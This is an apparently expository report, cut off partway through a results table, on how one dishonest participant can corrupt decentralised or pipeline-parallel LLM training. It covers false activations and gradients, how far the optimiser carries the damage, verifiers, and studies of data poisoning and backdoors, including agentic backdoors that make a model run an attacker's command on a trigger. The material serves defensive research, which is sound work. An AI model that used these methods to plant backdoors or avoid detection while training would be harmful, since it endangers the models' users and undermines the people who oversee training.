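# Security of decentralised and pipeline-parallel training: what a single dishonest participant can change

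## How one model is trained on many machines

Decentralised training uses machines that belong to different owners to train one neural network, exchanging results over the internet. A participant is one machine, or a group of machines under one owner, that does part of the arithmetic. Nobody controls all the machines, so any participant could send the others a wrong result, by fault or on purpose. How much harm that does depends on how the participants divide the work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, distinguishes this community-driven training from a large company's training run spread over several of its own data centres. In the company's run, one owner is still responsible for every machine.

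Developers of decentralised training cite cost and control as reasons for it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) argues that pooling cheap, scattered hardware lowers the barrier to training large models. Nous Research also promises lower costs, while Pluralis, a research lab, wants models that the contributors own collectively. An independent analysis, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the frontier models of the day. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold at the frontier, but the analysis judged it unlikely that they would catch up this decade. Covenant-72B, finished later, took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations (at the usual six per weight per token), which is still within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs.

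### One training step

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a set of probabilities for the next token. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine how the function behaves. A large model has billions of them, arranged in layers. Each layer transforms the vectors of numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes the results on. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time.

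One step of training begins with the forward pass, in which the machine runs a batch of text through the layers from first to last to predict each next token. It then computes the loss, a single number for how bad those predictions were. The correct answers come from the text itself, since the target is the input shifted by one token. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, the loss for that token is −log p, which is 0 at p = 1, 0.69 at p = 1/2 and 4.6 at p = 1/100. The machine averages these values over the batch.

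The machine then runs the backward pass. It works back from the loss to the first layer, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of these numbers is the weight gradient. Finally, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

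The simplest optimiser uses a gradient once and forgets it. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight. With g for the current gradient of that weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight: the momentum, m, and, loosely, the variance, v. It moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v and also shrinks it slightly towards zero. A correction for the first few steps makes no difference here. Both averages carry over to later steps. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values that Lidin and colleagues used, a gradient enters the momentum at a tenth of its size and keeps about half of that influence seven steps later. Its influence on the variance takes about fourteen steps to halve. An unusual gradient therefore keeps affecting the weights for a while after the step that produced it.

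### Full copies and slices

There are two basic ways to spread this step over many participants.

In data parallelism, every participant stores the whole model and both running averages. Each runs the forward and backward passes on a different share of the batch to compute its own weight gradient. The M participants then exchange gradients and compute the average, ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_M)/M. Their copies of the model remain identical because they all start from the same weights and apply the same ḡ.

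Memory limits the size of the model a machine can train. A model with 7.5 billion weights, at four bytes each, takes up 30 gigabytes. The gradient and the two running averages take another 30 gigabytes each, bringing the total to 120 gigabytes before the machine stores any intermediate results. As Fortune (2025) explained in a report on Pluralis, requiring small machines to download the entire model limits how large the model can be.

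Pipeline parallelism removes that ceiling by cutting the model into stages, each a group of consecutive layers, and giving a participant only one of them. In the forward pass the participant receives an activation, the vector of numbers that the previous stage computed. It runs its own layers on this and sends the result to the next stage. In symbols close to those that Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, use, stage s computes

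h_s = f_s(h_{s−1}; θ_s)

where θ_s stands for the weights of that stage alone. In the backward pass the participant receives an activation gradient from the next stage: a vector that says how h_s should change to lower the loss. From this vector and the input h_{s−1} it can work out two things, namely the weight gradient for its own layers and the activation gradient that the previous stage needs. It keeps the first and sends the second. The first stage takes in the tokens and the last computes the loss. A stage in the middle handles neither.

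Data centres also use both kinds of parallelism. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs with these and two others (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). One of the others, tensor parallelism, splits the arithmetic inside a single layer and needs so much traffic that data centres confine it to one server. Internet connections are far slower than data-centre links. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) gives the example of a 32-layer model with 7.5 billion weights, in which the activation for one sequence of about 4,000 tokens is 67 megabytes. Sending it takes 5.6 milliseconds over a data-centre link and around five seconds at 100 megabits per second. Pluralis compresses activations about a hundredfold, which cuts the five seconds to about 50 milliseconds.

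Larger models also spend a smaller share of their training time in a pipeline waiting for the network. Widening a model's layers increases the computation roughly with the square of the width, but increases the activations sent between machines only in proportion to the width.

### Four stages, eight replicas

Large runs over the internet can combine the two methods. If Snewin's 32-layer model is cut into 4 stages of 8 layers and each stage is given to 8 participants, the run has 8 replicas of every stage and 32 participants in all. The label (2,3) refers to the participant that holds replica 3 of stage 2.

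Suppose the batch has 256 sequences, 32 for each of the eight pipelines. One of the sequences assigned to the third pipeline starts at (1,3), which turns the tokens into vectors, runs layers 1 to 8 and sends the activation to (2,3). That participant runs layers 9 to 16 and sends its activation to (3,3), and so on to (4,3), which predicts the next tokens and computes the loss. Working backwards, (4,3) then computes the weight gradient for layers 25 to 32, adds it to a running sum, and sends an activation gradient to (3,3). The same happens at each stage until the gradients reach (1,3). Each sequence therefore requires six transfers between stages, three in each direction. Without compression, these would take about half a minute on a 100-megabit line, so (1,3) starts the next sequence while (2,3) is still working on the current one.

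Once all 256 sequences have gone through, the eight participants in stage 2 hold different weight gradients for the same eight layers, because each processed different text. They average these gradients in an operation called all-reduce, in which each replica's gradient counts for one eighth. In one common form, each participant is responsible for one eighth of the gradient, collects that portion from the other seven, averages it and sends back the result. All eight then apply the same AdamW step and again hold the same weights. Stages 1, 3 and 4 do the same, each among its own replicas, and the stages never exchange weight gradients.

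The same 32 participants could have divided the model differently:

| Arrangement | Each participant stores | Receives | Sends | Gradients in each average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 full copies | all 32 layers | averaged weight gradient | its own weight gradient | 32 |
| One pipeline of 32 stages | 1 layer | activations from the stage before, activation gradients from the stage after | activations to the stage after, activation gradients to the stage before | no averaging |
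| 4 stages × 8 replicas | 8 layers | activations, activation gradients, and the averaged weight gradient for its stage | activations, activation gradients, and its own weight gradient for its stage | 8 |

*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also points out that participants with full copies of the model exchange gradients once per step, whereas a pipeline has an exchange at every boundary between stages, in both directions.

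### Fixed and random routes

In the example so far, (1,3) always sends its activations to (2,3). The 32 participants form eight separate pipelines, and each participant communicates with at most one neighbour before it and one after it. This arrangement is reasonable for identical machines in one building. Over the internet, one slow participant delays its entire pipeline, and the pipeline stops if any participant leaves.

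*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed grid with temporary pipelines. A light process called a trainer, which holds no weights and needs no GPU, takes a small piece of the batch (a microbatch) and chooses, stage by stage, which replica will process it. With four stages of eight replicas, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible routes. The trainer tracks the processing time each machine has used and gives the next microbatch to the one with the smallest total, so faster machines get more work. A machine twice as fast as its seven peers would handle about 22 per cent of the stage's work, compared with an equal share of 12.5 per cent. If a machine fails to answer, the trainer gives the microbatch to another replica and bans the machine until it announces itself again.

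Machines can also change stage. In the SWARM experiments, the system moved machines every 300 seconds from the stage with the most spare capacity to the most overloaded one, where they downloaded the current weights and optimiser averages from their new peers. Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model of about one billion weights this way on 400 cheap cloud machines for about four weeks, and its loss fell much as it did in an ordinary data-parallel run on 128 stronger GPUs. This is good evidence that random routing does not spoil learning when machines disappear without warning. It is not evidence about dishonest participants, because the machines were rented instances and none had an owner who wanted to cheat.

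*Agora*, the system that Avraham and colleagues built on the same idea, puts the trainer between all the stages. Each participant sends its activations to the trainer, which forwards them to the next participant. In the backward pass, the trainer goes through the participants in reverse order and sends each one its original input and the activation gradient. The participant first repeats its forward pass. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the September 2026 run dropped this arrangement and let participants send microbatches directly to one another. This change matters for security because a trainer that carries every activation is an obvious place to inspect them.

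Random routing also changes which machines a participant contacts. Under the fixed grid, (2,3) sends its activations only to (3,3), whereas under SWARM it has soon sent activations to all eight replicas of stage 3.

### Averaging less often

Home internet connections are too slow for exchanging weight gradients at every step. Epoch AI estimates that, for a model of 671 billion weights and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, plain data parallelism would take eight days per update and 5,000 years for the full training run.

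Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that participants with full copies should mostly work alone. All M participants start a round from the same weights θ_old. Each takes H steps with AdamW on its own data and arrives at its own weights θ_m. Only then do they communicate, and what they average is the distance each has travelled:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights. Every participant starts the next round from these updated weights. If the outer optimiser just subtracts Δ, the result is the plain average of the M sets of weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with a form of momentum, so here too earlier rounds have some influence on later ones.

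Their main test used a model of 150 million weights, eight participants and H = 500. The model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for a run that used the same amount of data and computation but synchronised at every step. The participants communicated 500 times less than in that run. It is less clear whether the method works as well at larger scale. Epoch AI interprets later scaling experiments as showing that going from one participant to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Lidin and colleagues chose a much shorter interval, H = 30, for their 72-billion-weight model, and compressed each message by sending only 64 of every 4,096 numbers.

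DiLoCo makes a participant's work harder to check. A weight gradient reflects one batch, while a DiLoCo message combines the results of dozens or hundreds of steps. The receivers can see where the participant's weights ended up, but not the steps in between.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which participants never wait for each other. A central synchroniser merges the weights of whichever participants have reported in time, and gives more influence to those that have processed more tokens. Participants report their own token counts, which is harmless when one company owns all of them.

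Pipelines can also use infrequent averaging. In the 8.6-billion-weight run that Avraham and colleagues describe, each replica applies its weight gradients locally and never sends them to other machines. Every 20 steps, the replicas of a stage average a small fraction of their weights. The four-by-eight example follows SWARM's simpler rule of averaging weight gradients across replicas at every step.

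### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training described above is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast, mostly general body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then repeats the same training step on chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. Either way of splitting the work therefore suits both phases, and the choice depends largely on memory. *Orion-100B*, by Macrocosmos AI, a developer that uses pipelines, notes that most public efforts have given every participant the full model.

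Fine-tuning takes much less training than pre-training, so it may not need outside participants. Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens in pre-training and 14.8 billion in fine-tuning, a little over one per cent as many. Its developers did the fine-tuning separately, after the open run. Keeping fine-tuning separate is a matter of convenience, though, and Nous Research did all of its post-training for Hermes 4.3 over a distributed network.

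Reinforcement learning splits across machines differently. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better answers more probable. Writing answers takes a lot of computing but no backward pass, so it suits scattered machines with slow connections. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model this way. Outside participants downloaded the current model and generated answers, while trusted central machines computed all the gradients and sent out new weights. According to Epoch AI, generating the answers used four times as much computing as training on them. Answers from a slightly outdated copy of the model, commonly two to five steps old, can still be used, which leaves time for the new weights to reach participants. An outside participant in such a run sends no activations or gradients, and can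 influence the weights only through the answers and scores it submits.

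## What each participant is trusted with, compared with a single data centre

A company that trains a model in its own data centre chooses the text, writes the code and installs it on every machine. The machines exchange activations and gradients without checking them, as the participants in a decentralised run do. This is reasonable because every machine runs the company's program and nobody outside is supposed to be able to change it. If the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can look in the logs for the machine and the text involved, go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages) and repeat the same steps on other hardware.

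In a decentralised run, the coordinator (whoever organises the run) also gives every participant the same program, but the owner of each machine decides what it runs. The owner can edit the program, overwrite the weights in memory and make up the logs. The other participants see only the messages they receive, and they trust that these came from applying the right layers to the right input.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and know, and about who else is honest. The simplest one for a data centre is that every machine is honest, which is only roughly true.

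### Where one owner's control runs out

An employee with permission to change the training code or replace a checkpoint can alter every layer of the model at once, which a participant running a single pipeline stage cannot do directly. An intruder who takes over the software that manages the machines has the same power, and a supplier who ships a tampered software library may have it too. The company can restrict access, require a second person to approve code changes, and inspect any machine it suspects. The coordinator of a decentralised run needs the same precautions for its own staff and servers, but it cannot inspect the participants' machines.

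Hardware also fails without anyone tampering with it. Meta restarted the training of its OPT model more than a hundred times because of hardware failures, according to Lu and colleagues. Those failures were visible, but in silent data corruption a faulty chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, so the next calculation uses the number as if it were correct. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, using real faulty machines that a cloud company's automatic checks had taken out of service. They trained models on these and on healthy machines, and made the computation repeatable to isolate the effect of the faults. Most of the gradient errors were fairly small, but some models still ended up with different weights, and some runs had spikes in the loss.

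Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also found both brief spikes and lasting changes to the weights. They propose repeating the latest training step whenever an update looks harmful, and tested this on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), a wrong value can pass through activations and gradients into the weights while the loss looks normal. The paper also reports that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful, because some errors fade while others bias later updates.

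A dishonest participant's false message takes the same route into the weights as a faulty chip's error, which is why the term "Byzantine" covers both faults and malice. These experiments show that wrong numbers can get into a model even under one careful owner. But a chip's errors are accidental, so we can learn little from the experiments about numbers that somebody has picked to look normal or to serve a purpose.

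### Poisoned web text

The company also has limited control over its text. It chooses which web pages to include, but strangers wrote them, and one of them may have intended to plant a backdoor. Researchers used to measure this danger as a percentage of the training text. By that measure, large models seemed fairly safe, because most attackers could not write even 0.1 per cent of a huge corpus.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write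 normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

This may be because two effects roughly cancel. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

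The figure of 250 is for a very simple behaviour, which the researchers measured as soon as pre-training ended. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a separate experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran both stages of training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus, then trained the resulting models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command whenever the trigger appeared.

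The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was a kind of file path that could come up in ordinary use, the 4-billion-weight model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the 1.7-billion-weight model and 13.1 per cent for the 0.6-billion-weight model. All three were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the larger models were no safer. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

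However, 0.1 per cent of that corpus is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using a rarer trigger that was weaker to begin with, the success rate fell from 20 per cent of prompts to 1.4 per cent. That comparison rests on single training runs, and an intermediate amount of poison succeeded slightly less often than the smallest. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough to plant any behaviour an attacker chooses.

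Making a model worse in general seems to depend on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training. If this holds more widely, someone who wants to spoil a model through web pages has to write more of them as the corpus grows, while someone who wants a simple backdoor may not.

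All of this applies to decentralised runs too, since they train on much the same web text. But in a decentralised run, some participants can add text directly, without having to get it past anyone's filters.

### What each position can read and change

A participant's powers depend on its position in the training setup. The table uses the earlier 4-by-8 example, except in the row for a full copy, where 32 participants each hold the whole model. "Indirectly" means that an honest machine changes its own weights because it received a false number.

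| Position | Reads | Weights it can rewrite | Messages it can falsify | Reaches only indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, (1,3) | training text; activation gradients from stage 2 | its own copy of layers 1–8 | activations to stage 2; its weight gradient for layers 1–8 | layers 9–32; the other seven copies of layers 1–8 |
| Intermediate stage, (2,3) | activations from stage 1; activation gradients from stage 3 | its own copy of layers 9–16 | activations to stage 3; activation gradients to stage 1; its weight gradient for layers 9–16 | layers 1–8 and 17–32; the other seven copies of layers 9–16 |
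| Last stage, (4,3) | activations from stage 3; the correct next tokens; the model's predictions | its own copy of layers 25–32 | activation gradients to stage 3; the loss it reports; its weight gradient for layers 25–32 | layers 1–24; the other seven copies of layers 25–32 |
| Holder of a full copy | its share of the text; the whole model | its own copy of all 32 layers | its weight gradient for every layer | the other 31 copies |
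| Router or verifier | the activations and activation gradients that pass through it | none | any message it forwards; its choice of route; a verifier's reports of cheating | all 32 layers |

Participant (2,3)'s own weight gradient counts for only one eighth of its stage's average. But in the common form of all-reduce, it also computes part of that average for the other replicas and could send them a false result.

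The owner of (2,3) can rewrite the weights in its copy of layers 9 to 16, but the other seven copies do not receive the change directly, because the eight replicas exchange gradients and never compare weights. The change does affect the activations and gradients that (2,3) computes from then on. It would also spread if a newcomer downloaded the stage's weights from (2,3), or if the coordinator took the finished model from that copy. In a system that periodically averages weights, as Agora does, part of the change would go into the average. In a pipeline without replicas, there is only one copy of each stage, so whatever the participant writes there becomes part of the model.

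The end stages handle data that (2,3) never receives. (1,3) reads the text and could run a different text through its layers. This alone would mostly spoil the training, because (4,3) would still compare the predictions with the next tokens of the original text. (4,3) could compute the loss against the wrong next tokens and send back gradients that push the earlier layers towards predicting them. If one owner held both (1,3) and (4,3) in a fixed pipeline, it could supply a text with the matching next tokens, and the honest stages in between would learn from it as though it came from the corpus.

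A participant with a full copy can do this alone. The average of the 32 weight gradients is the gradient for the whole batch, so text that one participant adds has the same effect as the same text in the shared corpus. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used come to about 420,000 tokens. With 8 sequences of about 4,000 tokens in each step, one of the 32 participants could train on them all in about thirteen steps. That may not be enough to plant a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues spread their documents over the whole run, and in another experiment the model needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into each batch. But the participant supplies about three per cent of the text at every step, however large the corpus is, and few people who post pages on the web could supply that share.

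A router holds no model weights, but it can affect all of them by changing the messages it forwards. Dolatabadi and colleagues propose that routers also act as verifiers, which would allow them to replace a suspect message with a stored average. This is safe only if the coordinator runs the routers, and Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that it can afford to. A router costs about $0.15 an hour on a commercial cloud, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains one stage of a 4-billion-weight model. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave open how to authenticate volunteers who run routers. Runs in which participants send messages directly to one another have no routers.

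### Why a participant might cheat

Some participants only want to avoid work. If a run rewards contributors with money, reputation or access to the finished model, a participant gains by sending something that looks like a result without doing the calculation. Dolatabadi and colleagues mention trivial updates, exaggerated claims of work done, and staying idle until training is nearly over. Such a participant has no interest in harming the model and would probably prefer not to, since harm attracts attention, but a vector of zeros does the same damage whatever the sender's motive.

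Other participants may want to disrupt training. They can withhold updates, flood the system with useless messages or send noise, and they need to know very little about the model to do it. If they succeed, anyone watching the loss can see that something is wrong, but Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that this does not necessarily identify the attacker.

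Someone who plants a backdoor needs the loss to fall as usual and the model to do well on ordinary tests, because a coordinator who notices a problem can go back to an earlier checkpoint. This takes more preparation than sending noise, since the attacker has to change one particular behaviour and leave the rest alone.

Researchers usually call an attack "untargeted" if it makes the model worse in general and "targeted" if it plants a particular behaviour. In their 2023 preprint, Lu and colleagues swap these definitions, saying that targeted attacks stop the model from learning and untargeted ones insert backdoors. Later in the preprint, they return to the usual meanings and call their own disruption attack untargeted.

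A participant may also want to extract other people's data. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers reconstructed training inputs from gradients, or recovered the labels with complete accuracy. Other attacks infer a property of the data or whether it included a particular record. Even the activations that reach an intermediate stage depend on the text. The risk is small when the text comes from the public web and serious when a hospital or law firm fine-tunes a model on its own files. Extraction doesn't change the model, so checks on the training results cannot reveal it. The usual protections are encryption, which slows training, and added noise, which makes the model less accurate if there is enough to protect the data.

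### Who three studies presume honest

Three groups have tested attacks on pipelines, and their results depend heavily on which parties they assumed were honest. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a disruption attack that they consider easy for a malicious stage to carry out. The table follows their 2023 preprint, which sets out the assumptions in detail.

| | Lu and colleagues | Dolatabadi and colleagues | Ersoy and colleagues |
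|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the attack | disruption | disruption | backdoor |
| Arrangement | one pipeline | several replicas of every stage | one pipeline of four stages |
| Presumed honest | first and last stages; central server | first and last layers; verifiers; everyone during a warm-up period; the averaging of weight gradients | every stage except the attacker's |
| Number of attackers | one, which takes over a random stage in a set share of steps | fewer than half of each stage; usually 2 or 3 of 8 in the tests | one, which holds the same intermediate stage throughout |
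| Cooperation | none | none at first; in later tests some attack together | none |
| What the attackers know | nothing special for the basic attack | little in most tests; in one, how the verifier works | the original model and how the coordinator divided it; neither the text nor the output |

Lu and colleagues model an attacker that appears in a random stage and attacks in, for example, 30 or 70 per cent of the steps. By contrast, a real participant who owns one stage of a single pipeline stays in that stage and can attack in every step. With eight replicas per stage, that participant would handle about one eighth of the sequences. The attack rates in the preprint therefore cannot be converted directly into a number of dishonest owners.

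Dolatabadi and colleagues allow many more attackers, but need an honest majority in every stage. If the coordinator assigns participants to stages at random, they prove that this holds with probability at least 1 − ε as long as the number of attackers, b, satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

for p stages with d replicas each. In the example, p = 4 and d = 8. For 95 per cent certainty the right-hand side is 16 − 16.7, which is negative, so the formula does not guarantee safety for any number of attackers. It is a cautious bound, however, and for a run this small one can count the possible assignments directly. With five attackers among the 32 participants, every stage has an honest majority about 97 per cent of the time. With six, the figure drops to about 91 per cent. In their main experiments Dolatabadi and colleagues did not rely on chance, and simply fixed the proportion of attackers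 in each stage.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also begin with a warm-up in which everyone is honest, so that the verifiers can learn what normal messages look like. In the main experiments, this lasted for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. They suggest that a coordinator could arrange it by training on its own machines before letting the public in. They leave false weight gradients to other defences, so their guarantee covers only the messages that pass between stages.

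The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' study works alone and cannot see the text, but it knows the model from which fine-tuning starts and can prepare on its own machine beforehand. A plain disruption attack does not need this advantage. Knowing the model is realistic for open fine-tuning, where the starting model is normally public. The attacker must also know which layers it will hold, although it could prepare for every possible stage with extra work. It sends results computed correctly from weights it has altered, whereas the attackers in the two disruption studies send false results.

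All three studies exclude the end stages. Lu and colleagues treat these stages as immune because they supply the data and the answers, and Dolatabadi and colleagues assume they are honest for much the same reason. Ersoy and colleagues consider them a separate problem, because a participant that can read and change the text can use known data-poisoning methods.

The share of machines that must be trusted depends on the length of the pipeline. In the 4-by-8 example, stages 1 and 4 contain 16 of the 32 participants. Dolatabadi and colleagues also want at least one trusted machine in every stage, which adds two more, so the coordinator would have to vouch for 18 machines. In their main set-up, with 16 stages of eight replicas, the same rule gives 30 out of 128. A long pipeline can therefore leave most of the work to strangers, but a short one hardly can. None of the three studies measured what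 happens when a stranger holds the first or last stage.

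## How a false activation or gradient spreads through the model

If an intermediate participant such as (2,3) sends a false activation forwards, the error affects the update of every stage in the model. A false activation gradient sent backwards affects only the stages before the attacker's, at least for one step.

### Following the error with the chain rule

Take a single pipeline of p stages. Each stage computes h_s = f_s(h_{s−1}; θ_s), as before, with h_0 for the input text. The whole model is then one function applied to the result of another:

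h_p = f_p( … f_2( f_1(h_0; θ_1); θ_2) … ; θ_p)

With L for the loss, write g_s for the activation gradient ∂L/∂h_s that stage s receives. (The last stage works out g_p from the loss itself.) The chain rule gives each stage two formulas for its backward pass:

weight gradient of stage s = (∂f_s/∂θ_s)ᵀ g_s

g_{s−1} = (∂f_s/∂h_{s−1})ᵀ g_s

The derivatives in brackets are tables of numbers. They give the change in each output of the stage when one of its weights, or one of its inputs, changes slightly. The ᵀ means that the stage uses the table in reverse, from outputs back to inputs. The entries depend on the stage's weights and on the input it received in the forward pass. Applying the second formula again and again gives

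g_s = (∂f_{s+1}/∂h_s)ᵀ ⋯ (∂f_p/∂h_{p−1})ᵀ g_p

so the weight gradient of a stage depends on the forward pass through all the stages after it.

Suppose stage k sends a false activation in place of h_k. Each later stage runs its layers correctly but on a wrong input, so it produces a wrong result. The last stage then computes the loss for a prediction the model would not have made from the correct h_k, so g_p is wrong. Every other activation gradient is computed from g_p, so the stages before the attacker update their weights using a wrong gradient, even though their forward pass was correct. The stages after the attacker have both a wrong input and a wrong gradient.

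Suppose that stage k does its forward pass honestly but sends back a false gradient g_{k−1}. The stages after k have already finished their backward pass for this text, using correct numbers, so only stages 1 to k−1 compute their weight gradients from the false message. The loss for this step is also correct, so monitoring it can't reveal a problem until the next step at the earliest. By then the earlier stages have the wrong weights, and the later stages begin to adapt to activations computed with them.

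The attacker's position therefore matters much more for gradients than for activations. In a model with 16 stages, a false gradient from stage 3 directly reaches two stages, and one from stage 14 directly reaches thirteen. A false activation from either stage reaches all sixteen.

The formulas show where an error goes, but its size on arrival depends on the stages in between. A small error δ in h_k becomes roughly

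(∂f_p/∂h_{p−1}) ⋯ (∂f_{k+1}/∂h_k) δ

at the output. If each of ten later stages stretched the error by a factor of 1.2, it would grow about sixfold. If each shrank it by a factor of 0.8, about a tenth would remain. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that an error from an early stage may become noticeable only several stages later, where an honest participant seems to be the source.

### An example with three weights

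In a minimal example, three stages each multiply their input by a single weight. The weights are 1, 2 and 1, and the input and target are both 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(output − 1)².

When everyone is honest, stage 1 sends 1, stage 2 sends 2, and stage 3 produces an output of 2. The error is 1 and the loss is 0.5. In the backward pass, each stage multiplies the gradient it receives by its input to get its weight gradient, and by its weight to get the activation gradient it sends back. Stage 3 starts from the error of 1, so its weight gradient is 2 × 1 = 2 and it sends back 1 × 1 = 1. Stage 2 gets a weight gradient of 1 × 1 = 1 and sends back 2 × 1 = 2. Stage 1 gets a weight gradient of 1 × 2 = 2. The output is too large, so all three weight gradients are positive and all three weights should fall.

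If stage 2 flips the sign of its output, it sends −2 to stage 3 instead of 2. Stage 3 produces −2, an error of −3. Stage 3's weight gradient is (−2) × (−3) = 6, and it sends −3 back to stage 2. Stage 2 runs its backward pass with its true weight and sends 2 × (−3) = −6 to stage 1. Stage 1 therefore gets a weight gradient of −6 instead of 2, so it raises its weight when it should lower it.

If stage 2 instead does its forward pass honestly but flips the sign of the gradient it sends back, stage 1 gets −2 and stage 3 still has its correct gradient of 2.

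| | All honest | Stage 2 flips its activation | Stage 2 flips only the gradient it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in this step | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight gradient, stage 1 | 2 | −6 | −2 |
| Weight gradient, stage 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Weight gradient, stage 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| True loss after the update | 0.415 | 0.523 | 0.489 |

The last row gives the loss after each stage subtracts 0.01 times its gradient from its weight, measured by an honest forward pass with the new weights. The honest update lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.415. The false gradient lowers it only about an eighth as much, and the false activation raises it.

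Part of the harm comes from the mismatch between the forward and backward passes. If stage 2 had flipped both its activation and the gradient it sent back, stage 1 would have received 6, which is the correct gradient for a model with a sign change built into the middle. The honest stages could gradually learn to work with that sign change. When stage 2 flips only the activation, stage 1's update increases the loss for that model too.

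### How the optimiser prolongs the damage

Once the optimiser has moved the weights, they stay moved until later gradients push them back. AdamW also carries a false gradient forward in its two running averages. Suppose that stage 1 in the example has had a gradient of 2 for many steps, so that m = 2, v = 4 and m/√v = 1. Call this full speed. Then one false gradient of −6 arrives. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95,

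m = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−6) = 1.2

v = 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 36 = 5.6

and m/√v drops to 0.51. The weight still moves in the right direction, but at half speed. If all later gradients are an honest 2, it has recovered to 72 per cent of full speed after seven steps and 83 per cent after fourteen.

If the false gradient is −600 instead of −6, m becomes −58 and √v becomes 134, so m/√v is −0.43. Dividing by √v keeps the step small, but the momentum stays negative for another 32 steps, and the weight moves the wrong way in each of them. After that, the inflated variance slows the weight. A hundred honest steps after the false gradient, it is still moving at about a fifth of full speed.

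Developers usually cap the length of the gradient before the optimiser uses it, as Dolatabadi and colleagues did in their experiments. The cap shrinks an extremely long gradient but does not correct one of ordinary length that points in the wrong direction.

Higher momentum spreads the effect of a false gradient over more steps without reducing its total contribution to the momentum. Over all later steps, the contributions add up to (1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1 times that gradient, whatever the value of β. Dolatabadi and colleagues also suggest that higher momentum makes training more robust because each new gradient counts for less, but this is true only of a single step. To undo an attack, a coordinator has to restore both the weights and the running averages from before it.

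### One dishonest stage in fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues seem to have been the first to demonstrate these attacks on language models. They took two pre-trained models, OPT (350 million weights) and GPT-2 (1.5 billion), and split each across six machines in a single pipeline. They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text (wikitext), arXiv abstracts or web pages (OpenWebText). One of the middle stages sent a false message in 30 or 70 per cent of the steps.

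In the forward attack, the dishonest stage flipped the sign of every number in its activation, as in the scalar example. In the backward attack, it replaced the activation gradient with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the perplexity of each model after training.

| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 30% | Forward, 70% | Backward, 30% | Backward, 70% |
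|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, wikitext | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
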